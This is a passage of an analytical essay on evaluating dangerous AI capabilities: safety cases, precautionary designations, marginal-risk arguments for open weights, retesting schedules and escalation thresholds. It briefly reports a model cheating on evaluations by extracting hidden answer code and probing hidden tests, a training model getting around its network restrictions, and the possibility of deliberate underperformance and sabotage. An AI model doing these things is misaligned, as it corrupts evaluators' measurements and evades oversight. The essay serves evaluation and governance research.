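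Some attacks will be unlike any seen before, so evaluators cannot write tests for them in advance. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. An open-weight developer cannot take its model offline because other people hold copies. Goemans and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight and a more comprehensive account of possible harms.

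Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will probably not find the best harness for any given task, so the team has to argue that it is competitive enough with outsiders. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators follow public leaderboards to learn which techniques work best, although some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. Once a developer has published the weights, news of a better technique comes too late to affect the release.

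The premise that nothing improves during deployment is the hardest to defend for open weights. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways to support it. A developer can keep testing the model after release, but this helps only if the weights are secure, so that the developer can withdraw the model. Otherwise, the developer needs to show a *margin of safety*, meaning that the model is far from having the dangerous capability. Evaluators can measure this margin by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails even those, a moderately better harness is unlikely to make it dangerous.

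A large margin is convincing for a very weak model, such as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that Clymer and colleagues give as an example. Such a margin is harder to establish near the frontier. Anthropic's original safety policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and dangerous ones. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The same review, kept in the policy's public log (Anthropic, 2026), found that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best.

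Suppose confidence in each of the six premises is 95 per cent, and publishing the weights reduces it to 70 per cent for these three. Confidence that all six hold then falls from 74 to 29 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how an argument that is adequate for a hosted model can fail when the same model is available to download.

### From "absent" to "cannot be ruled out"

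In 2024, Goemans et al. and Balesni et al. both observed that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. By spring 2025, Anthropic was no longer sure it could make that argument for biological weapons.

Under Anthropic's safety policy at the time, a model would reach the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the threshold, although the model had improved on some proxy tasks.

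Its successor, Claude Opus 4, was clearly better at those tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports stronger results on acquiring viruses and more worrying behaviour in sessions with expert testers, some of whom found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for stronger protections, though it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, the first time it had used that standard.

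The decision was possible because, as Anthropic explained at the time, the policy applies the stronger standard both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. An inconclusive test therefore leads to more protection.

This rule makes sense when safeguards cost much less than the harm they prevent. Suppose they cost $1 million and would stop a harm of $1 billion. They are worth having if the chance of that harm is more than 1 in 1,000, so a developer should forgo them only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the harm won't happen. A few dozen tests that fail to find the capability cannot provide that much confidence.

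The ASL-3 protections included filters that read requests and answers as the model ran, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate work, and it kept the option of removing the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported the company's view that Opus 4 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. But CBRN-3 was about people with only basic training, who have more to learn from a model, so the precaution may still have been necessary.

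OpenAI made similar decisions. In 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with a browser and other software, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution in both cases, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A precautionary designation is a decision about safeguards, and someone who reads it as a measured capability will overestimate what the developer found.

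A developer may also treat a capability as present as a precaution, then later conclude that the model has it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. It designated the model Critical on 1 September.

Developers have had the same difficulty with other capabilities. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Later that month it rewrote the policy. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, says the new version puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more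 on an overall judgement of risk. According to the notes, that judgement was partly subjective for Mythos Preview because the model was already scoring near the top of many concrete tests.

### Where developers still claim absence

Developers still make absence claims, but now at higher thresholds. For example, Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, but it did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

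Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for developing new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse.

Anthropic used automated tests and evaluations run by people to judge whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the highly specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon, and concluded that it could not. In an outside review of the public evidence, MCNAIR noted that the assessment relied heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May.

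Human evaluations are probably better evidence, because no automated score directly measures whether a model can stand in for a leading specialist. But their results depend on which experts take part and how well they use the model. They are also slow, so a developer cannot easily repeat them each time someone releases a better scientific tool.

The conclusion also depends on how the developer words the threshold. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold, saying it wanted to track the threat more closely. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a change of substance.

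The change in wording matters for borderline models. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true under the new wording, because a model can help experts a great deal without replacing them. Under the old wording, the negative finding might have been harder to defend. Anyone comparing absence claims over time therefore has to check whether the threshold has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research.

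Developers also support claims that a new model lacks a capability by comparing it with an older model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and not close to substituting for Anthropic's own researchers. The comparison saves work and can draw on months of experience with the older model. However, any error in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one. A long series of models, each only slightly better than the last, could also cross a threshold without any single comparison looking alarming.

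### METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) ruled out a dangerous capability in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even though METR's main measurement had failed. That measurement estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 50% of the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

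The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Counting those attempts as failures gives the tidiest result, but it is risky when the claim is that a capability is absent. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this method may make it look weaker than it is.

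METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together, these suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

The conclusion is reasonable, mainly because the threshold is so high. If existing models had fully automated AI research, their developers would presumably have noticed, and a slightly better model is unlikely to do so either. This reasoning would be much weaker for a threshold just above what current models can do. It would also fail if Sol were a sudden jump that OpenAI's benchmarks did not detect. Mythos Preview had been that kind of jump in cybersecurity two months earlier.

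In an earlier review, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. METR could use that measurement to support its conclusion, whereas the conclusion about Sol rests entirely on other evidence.

Readers also have to trust the arrangement between METR and OpenAI. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the review as robust formal oversight.

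### The marginal-risk argument

When Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out a capability, they added safeguards and released their models. An open-weight developer has fewer options, because users can remove its filters and it cannot secure weights it has published. It can delay the release, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, or keep the weights private. Otherwise it needs another argument for release, usually that the marginal risk is small because people can already download a comparable model.

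The argument has a sound basis, because if a criminal can get the same help from a model that is already public, withholding a second one protects nobody and deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool. It is also easier to support with evidence than an inability argument. The developer needs only one success to show that another public model has the capability, and does not have to prove that its own model lacks it. OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss partly on a comparison with existing open models.

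But the developer still has to show that its model is not much better than the existing one, and this negative claim faces the usual problems of elicitation. The answer may also depend on the test, since GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 could be considered marginal on CyberGym but not on ExploitGym.

The existing model must also be available to the same people on similar terms. A closed model is a poor comparison for an open one, because its owner can watch for misuse and close accounts. Price also matters, because a new model that is no more capable than the old one but costs a tenth as much to run lets an attacker make ten times as many attempts on the same budget. If the two models make different mistakes, an attacker who combines them may do better than with either alone.

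A more general objection is that small increases add up. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the success rate of a certain attack by no more than 5 percentage points over the best model already public. If that model succeeds 5 per cent of the time, ten releases in a row could raise the rate to 55 per cent without breaking the rule, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. Two competing developers could take turns, each citing the other's latest model as proof that its own adds little.

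The tenth developer can reply that stopping its release would prevent only the last 5 points, because the other 45 are already public and nobody can withdraw them. That argument is correct about its own decision, but the series as a whole can be unsafe even if each decision in it was defensible.

A regulator could instead measure every release against the models that were public on a fixed date. With a total allowance of 15 points, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would not. This limits the total increase, but it favours whoever publishes first and has no effect on a developer outside the regulator's reach. If such a developer publishes the stronger model, the regulator has to decide whether to keep refusing models that no longer add anything to what is public.

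Defenders can adapt between small steps, which is an advantage over a sudden jump. How much this helps depends on the pace. Ten steps over ten years would give a hospital time to replace its old software, but ten steps in ten months probably would not.

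## Choosing what to monitor and how often to retest

A developer's finding that its model is too weak to be dangerous can go out of date when someone publishes a better harness. Evaluators can allow for this by reporting that they did not find the capability under the conditions they tested, and that the finding holds only until one of those conditions changes.

When a condition changes, the claim lapses because the old tests are no longer good evidence that the capability is missing. A lapse doesn't mean that someone now has the capability. The IAEA's conclusions about nuclear material lapse in the same way when inspectors lose access.

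### Writing a conditional claim

An evaluator can turn a set of failed tests into a conditional claim in four steps:

1. Write down everything the claim depends on, such as the models, harnesses and budgets in the test.
2. Attach an observable sign to each item, so that someone can tell when it has changed.
3. Name the person or team who will watch each sign, and how often they will check it.
4. Set an expiry date, after which the claim lapses even if nobody has noticed a change.

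The sign being monitored has to change if the capability improves. In 2026, ExploitGym was therefore a better choice than CyberGym, which was nearly saturated.

The expiry date covers changes that nobody is monitoring. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that such a change makes the claim false, the chance that the claim has become false is 14 per cent after three months and 26 per cent after six. An agency that can tolerate a 15 per cent chance of relying on a false claim should let the claim expire after three months.

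Too many conditions can make a claim useless. If a claim has five conditions and each has a 10 per cent chance of changing in a given month, the claim has a 41 per cent chance of lapsing within the month. The evaluators would then spend most of their time renewing it. They should include a condition only if a change in it would alter the answer, and otherwise ignore small improvements.

At least one developer already records something like this. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If a developer publishes these conditions, outsiders can watch for them too.

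### A claim about open-weight cyber capability

Suppose a government agency had made this claim on 31 July 2026, soon after the British and American tests of Kimi K3: "We have not found a system built from open-weight models that can build a working browser exploit without human help for $100 or less per flaw. This claim expires on 31 October." The agency might have monitored it as follows. The intervals and cut-offs are illustrative.

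| What the claim depends on | Source of data | Checking interval | Change that voids the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest public model | Model repositories, developers' announcements, benchmark results | Weekly, and at each major release | Someone publishes weights that beat the tested models at exploit-building |
| Best public harness | Agent leaderboards, code repositories, research papers | Every two weeks | A new harness lets a tested model build exploits it could not build before |
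| Price of a long run | Price lists for hosted models and rented chips | Monthly | $100 buys twice as many attempts as it did in the test |
| State of safeguards | Repositories of modified models, the agency's own checks | Weekly for a month after a release, then monthly | A public version carries out requests that the tested version refused |
| Signs of use in real incidents | Security companies, government agencies, groups that share intelligence on attacks | Weekly | Investigators confirm that an attacker used an open-weight model to build such an exploit |

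The agency's test team could monitor the models, harnesses, prices and safeguards. A national cybersecurity centre would be better placed to monitor incidents, because victims may already report attacks to it.

The model condition would have voided this claim at the end of August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The announcement on 14 August would have given the agency two weeks to prepare new tests. Without the condition, the claim would have stayed in force until 31 October.

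Harnesses need frequent checks because they can change within days, as AISLE's did in April. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code repositories, research papers and social media for new ways to improve existing models' performance. They cite a method of combining repeated attempts that let a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 match OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini on some tasks. Monitoring only new weights would miss this kind of gain.

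When attempts become cheaper, the same budget covers more of them. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, going from five attempts to ten raises the chance of at least one success from 23 to 40 per cent.

For open weights, the agency should test a version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Otherwise, a claim that the model lacks a capability may hold for only a few days, since developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

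A confirmed incident voids the claim even if every laboratory test still fails to show the capability. But an incident is confirmed only after the attack has happened, so the agency should rely on the other four conditions for early warning.

### Who can act when the claim lapses

In the Redwood Research post, Clymer proposes testing a deployment that stays fixed for a short period, then testing again as conditions change. This works best when the developer can act on the result.

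If a new harness makes a hosted model dangerous, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model for every user at once. The danger lasts only from the harness's publication until the developer responds.

If the weights are public, the developer can only warn other people, such as software maintainers, hospitals and the companies that host the model. Hosting companies can stop serving the model, but people who run it on their own machines can keep using it. How much the warning helps therefore depends on how quickly the recipients act on it.

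### Retesting rules in company frameworks

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the strongest ones, is built around conditions of this kind. It treats a model as safe from causing a catastrophe while all three of these remain true:

- The model is below the general capability of the strongest models of early 2024.
- It scores substantially lower than those models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
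- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If any of them fails, the developer has to run fuller tests and adopt safeguards based on the results. METR leaves the cut-off scores blank and supplies reference scores to help developers set them. On BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 33 per cent.

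Because the reference date is fixed, a developer cannot avoid fuller testing by pointing to stronger competitors.

Once the fuller tests apply, the developer repeats them for any model trained with at least four times the *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last model it tested, and at least every six months to account for better harnesses and other improvements made after training. These rules might not have triggered a retest of GLM-5.3 in time. It shared a base model with GLM-5.2, so it probably used less than four times the effective compute, and it appeared less than three months later. Developers therefore also need to retest when a model's scores rise sharply, whatever the cause.

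Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. It also updates a report if it has reason to think the basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example after further training or a serious incident. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed.

These rules are part of how OpenAI complies with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which also requires developers to monitor models after release, according to Goemans and colleagues. The rules call for a decision every six months, but not necessarily a new test. OpenAI can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the code's rules. The exception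 for unchanged capabilities is risky because the company may need to run new tests to find out whether they have changed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that these reports cover all the company's public models and any internal models that could pose significantly more risk. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a riskier internal model, it does so within 30 days of recognising the risk. These extra analyses are triggered by new Anthropic models, so a better third-party harness for an old model might not be covered until the next regular report.

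A verdict can change much faster than these schedules allow for. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities to concluding that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the change to further evidence and evaluations.

Developers also change their rules. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the four and a half months after version 3.0, including twice in April, according to its log. One revision gave its oversight trust more power over external reviews. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety framework in August. A conditional claim should therefore state which version of a threshold it uses. If the developer changes how it defines the danger, someone has to check whether the old tests still support the claim.

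### How the interval affects the delay

A capability that appears just after a test will go unnoticed at least until the next one. Let T be the interval between tests and s the probability that each test detects the capability. If the capability is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, the average wait for the next test is T/2. If each test has an independent chance of success, the evaluators will miss the capability an average of (1 − s)/s times, and each miss adds another interval. The average delay is therefore:

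T/2 + T(1 − s)/s = T(1/s − 1/2)

| Interval between tests | Each test detects it 90% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 months | 1.8 months | 4.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 6 months | 3.7 months | 9 months | 27 months |

Better tests can make up for less frequent ones. Testing every three months with a 90 per cent chance of detection gives almost the same average delay as testing every month with a 50 per cent chance. Testing every six months with a 50 per cent chance gives an average delay of nine months, longer than the 4 to 7 months that open-weight models have usually taken to match closed ones in cyber capabilities.

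The formula gives too optimistic a result if every test shares a fault, such as the one in Japan's first run of GLM-5.3, so evaluators should change the harness and methods between tests.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models evaluators trying to keep up with AI systems that become steadily more dangerous. Bova et al. place all dangers on a single scale, y, and assume that evaluators can rank tests by the level of danger each one detects. A system whose true level at time t is y_t fails every test for a higher level, so there are no false alarms. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, which is a lower bound on the true level.

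A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than y is:

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability that a system gets d units past a threshold without the tests detecting the crossing is e^(−kd). At one unit past the threshold, this probability is 14 per cent if k = 2 and 61 per cent if k = 0.5.

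Bova and colleagues work through examples on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and the danger rising by one unit per time step.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay if they detect it |
|---|---|---|
| High at every level | Close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| One quarter as high at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| High up to level 6, very low above it | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
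| One quarter as high up to level 6, very low above it | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average delay of 1.27 steps is lower than 1.5 only because it leaves out the crossings that the tests never detected. Reporting only the average delay would make the worst set of tests look better than it is.

The examples also show why evaluators need tests on both sides of the threshold. If they test mainly for dangers well above it, they miss the danger approaching and the delay increases by about one step. They may never detect the crossing if they have few tests above the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe capabilities. They also warn that competition can leave developers with less time and money to build harder tests. The estimates may then look accurate until systems exceed what the existing tests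 can measure, after which they suddenly fall behind.

More frequent testing helps less in this model than in the simple formula. Bova and colleagues assume that an unchanged test gives the same result each time, so new information comes only from new tests or from levels the system has newly reached. Frequent retesting can therefore show more precisely when the system reached a level, but it cannot compensate for weak tests. Real evaluations probably fall between this model and the simple formula, since rerunning an old task with a new harness may reveal something the first run missed.

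The model measures delay in steps of AI progress, which evaluators have to convert into months. If one step takes a year, a delay of 1.5 steps is 18 months, but if progress speeds up to one step every two months, the same delay is three months. Defenders then have less time to prepare, even though the evaluators notice the danger sooner.

Nobody can yet use the model to set a reliable testing schedule. Bova and colleagues chose its numbers for illustration, and they found it hard to estimate r(y) from real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. Real tests can produce false alarms, and an AI system may deliberately underperform. A single scale is a poor measure of capabilities that are uneven across tasks. A team could still use the model to find gaps in its tests, or to compare the value of adding a new test with that of running an old one more often.

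### What monitoring misses

Private modifications are the hardest changes to observe. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex harness around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Anthropic reported the group's campaign, but could not have done so if the group had run an open-weight model on its own chips.

Governments can also combine a model with things outside testers don't have, such as secret software flaws or classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as training with a thousand times more compute would have. Cloud companies might notice unusually heavy use of their chips, but ordinary customers also run long jobs, and inspecting those jobs more closely raises privacy problems.

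Incident reports also miss a great deal. Suppose victims report a fifth of the attacks that use AI-built exploits, investigators recognise the use of AI in 30 per cent of those reports, and they identify the model in half of those cases. Only 3 per cent of the attacks would then produce evidence that could void the claim, and it would take 23 attacks for the chance of even one confirmed case to reach 50 per cent. A few months without a confirmed case are therefore weak evidence that nobody is using the capability.

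Investigators can also attribute an exploit to the wrong source. If they attribute an open-weight model's exploit to a skilled human or a closed model, the absence claim stays in force when it should lapse. If they wrongly blame an open-weight model, the claim lapses unnecessarily and the agency spends money on new tests. The second mistake usually does less harm, so a credible report that an open-weight model was responsible is a good reason to retest, even if it is unconfirmed. The agency should still check who made the report, because AI developers may benefit from blaming a competitor's model.

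An agency cannot monitor private modifications directly, but it can imitate them. At each retest, a team could take the strongest public weights and spend a fixed amount of money and time trying to make them more dangerous. The claim would then cover what a group with, say, $1 million and three months could achieve with public components. It should explicitly exclude groups with more money or better data, because a lack of warning signs is very weak evidence about what those groups can do.

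## Setting escalation thresholds below the level of danger

Monitoring protects people only if somebody acts on the results. An *escalation threshold* is a level of evidence, fixed in advance, at which a stated response begins. It must be below the level of danger because models improve between tests and during the response. Tests also tend to understate what a model can do, so one that scores just under the dangerous level may already have reached it.

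### How large a margin to leave

The margin depends on how fast capabilities grow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures growth by the 80 per cent time horizon, which is how long an expert would need to do the cyber tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

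Suppose a government considers models dangerous once they can complete 20-hour cyber tasks at that rate. Let D be the dangerous level, d the doubling time, T the interval between tests and R the time the response takes. Let u be the allowance for under-elicitation, meaning the true time horizon divided by the measured one. In the worst case, the best models pass the alarm level just after a test. Nobody notices for T months, and the response takes another R months. Meanwhile the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^((T + R)/d). The alarm level should therefore be:

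A = D / (u × 2^((T + R)/d))

Over a 3-month interval and a 4-month response, scores would grow by a factor of 2.8. Multiplying by the 1.5 allowance for the test's underestimate gives a total margin of about 4.2, which puts the alarm near 4.8 hours (20 divided by 4.2). If the trend held, models would score 4.8 hours nearly ten months before they scored 20. Seven of those months cover the interval and the response, and the rest allows for the underestimate.

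| Assumptions | Margin | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.2 | 4.8 hours |
| Doubling time of 4 months | 5.0 | 4.0 hours |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 2.8 | 7.3 hours |
| 6 months between tests | 6.6 | 3.1 hours |
| Under-elicitation allowance of 3.3 | 9.3 | 2.2 hours |

The 4-month row is realistic. AISI calculates that METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The 8-month row uses AISI's own estimate from November 2025, made only three months before the 4.7-month estimate. An agency that relied on the 8-month estimate would have set the alarm at 7.3 hours. If the time horizon was really doubling every 4.7 months, the agency would have had about four months between the alarm and the danger level instead of seven, and it could have lost three of those waiting for the next test.

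The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out of AISI's data. It is less certain whether the trend will continue. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded it, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in cyber capabilities, which is the whole allowance for growth in this example. To leave room for one more jump of that size, the government would have to lower the alarm to 1.7 hours.

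An allowance of 1.5 for under-elicitation may also be too small. AISI used a simple harness and limited each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. It acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. The last row of the table uses the Lyptus result for GPT-5.3 Codex, whose time horizon rose from about three hours to more than ten with a larger token limit.

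A low escalation threshold has the practical advantage that evaluators can still measure whether a model has crossed it. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. With those tasks, evaluators could check whether a model had passed a threshold of 4.8 hours, but not whether it had reached one of 20 hours.

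R varies greatly between responses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If that were the whole response, the alarm could be set as high as 8.6 hours. But stopping a model only gives its developer time to make it safer. When a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

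Developers have found margins hard to set. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says it did so because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer. That describes the uncertainty fairly, but a developer that sets no margin is still estimating that a factor of one is enough.

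### When a probability is high enough to act

Often an agency has no reliable score, only a probability p that someone has the capability. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a missed danger, counting only the loss that the response would have prevented. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Responding is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when:

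p > C / (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, an agency should respond when the probability that the capability is present exceeds 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. It should therefore respond if its search left an 85 per cent probability of absence, because the remaining 15 per cent is above that threshold, but not if its search left 99 per cent.

The threshold is higher when the response is less effective. If a warning to hospitals would prevent only a quarter of the loss, L falls to 5 times C and the threshold rises to 17 per cent.

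Nobody can estimate p precisely, but an agency only needs to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. Estimates of L are just as rough. If L could be anywhere from 10 to 100 times C, the threshold is between 9 and 1 per cent. An agency that puts p at 20 per cent should act wherever L falls in that range, but one that puts p at 3 per cent has to narrow its estimate of L first.

### A ladder of responses

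Some responses impose a greater burden than others, so each can have its own threshold. In the table, a missed danger causes a loss of 100 units, and for simplicity every response would prevent all of that loss. The figures for burdens and losses are illustrative.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Respond when p exceeds | What happens after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test further | 0.5 | 0.5% | The agency has spent some money and time |
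| Warn defenders | 2 | 2% | Defenders have made repairs sooner than they needed to |
| Limit access to vetted users | 10 | 9% | The developer readmits other users |
| Delay the release | 25 | 20% | The developer releases the model later |

A decision-maker who has already taken one step should count only what the next step adds. If limiting access would prevent 80 of the 100 units, and also delaying the release would prevent the other 20 but add 15 units of loss, the threshold for adding the delay is 15/35, or 43 per cent.

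OpenAI applied two of these responses together in November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company offered this exploit-building model to a small group of vetted customers and planned to admit more over the following weeks. The company also sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. Its researchers had used the model to help build working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, so the maintainers had many flaws to repair before other people obtained a similar model.

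Brief responses that take few resources can start on very weak evidence. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring of models that use tools in August. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it covers. When the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic's precautionary designation of Claude Opus 4 followed the same logic.

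The threshold should be lowest for publishing weights, so that even a small probability of danger is enough to stop publication. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the harm can continue until the developer notices and withdraws it. Suppose that takes three months. Open weights may remain useful to attackers for three years, which would make L 12 times as large. If L is 20 times C for the hosted model, it is 240 times C for the open one, and the threshold falls from 4.8 to 0.4 per cent. Withholding weights by mistake may do more harm than withholding a hosted model, because open models bring benefits to researchers and defenders that hosted ones do not. Even if C were five times as large for the open model, the threshold would be only 2 per cent.

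The probability must also cover the model's useful life. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that outsiders can already obtain the capability from the weights, and a 1 per cent chance each month that someone finds a new way to do so. The probability rises to 23 per cent over two years. A delay such as Z.ai's two weeks keeps the choice open while it lasts. The threshold rises again under the marginal-risk argument if a comparable model is already public.

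### What current frameworks require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven addressed eliciting a model's full capability, which the allowance for under-elicitation depends on. The table uses METR's comparison except for Anthropic, whose policy has since changed.

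| Framework | What triggers action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model reaches one of four thresholds, such as significantly helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | For those weapons, protections at least as strong as ASL-3; for AI research, security projects and closer monitoring |
| OpenAI | High: a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. Critical: a new route without precedent | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
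| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations | Mitigations, with conditions for halting release or development |
| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft | An in-depth assessment rates a capability as low, medium, high or critical | The rating informs safeguards and the release decision |
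| Amazon | Evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold | The development team applies safeguards |

These triggers set different burdens of proof. Amazon's wording requires demonstrating that the model has crossed the threshold, which leaves no margin unless the threshold includes one. Under Anthropic's policy from October 2024 to February 2026, an inconclusive test was enough to trigger safeguards.

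Some companies also fix the date of the comparison, as METR's template for pre-frontier developers does. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

In all six frameworks, the company judges its own model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers already create the same risk. At OpenAI, an internal group approves the accounts of possible harm on which its thresholds are based. GovAI objects that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", since the policy requires outside review only in narrow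 circumstances.

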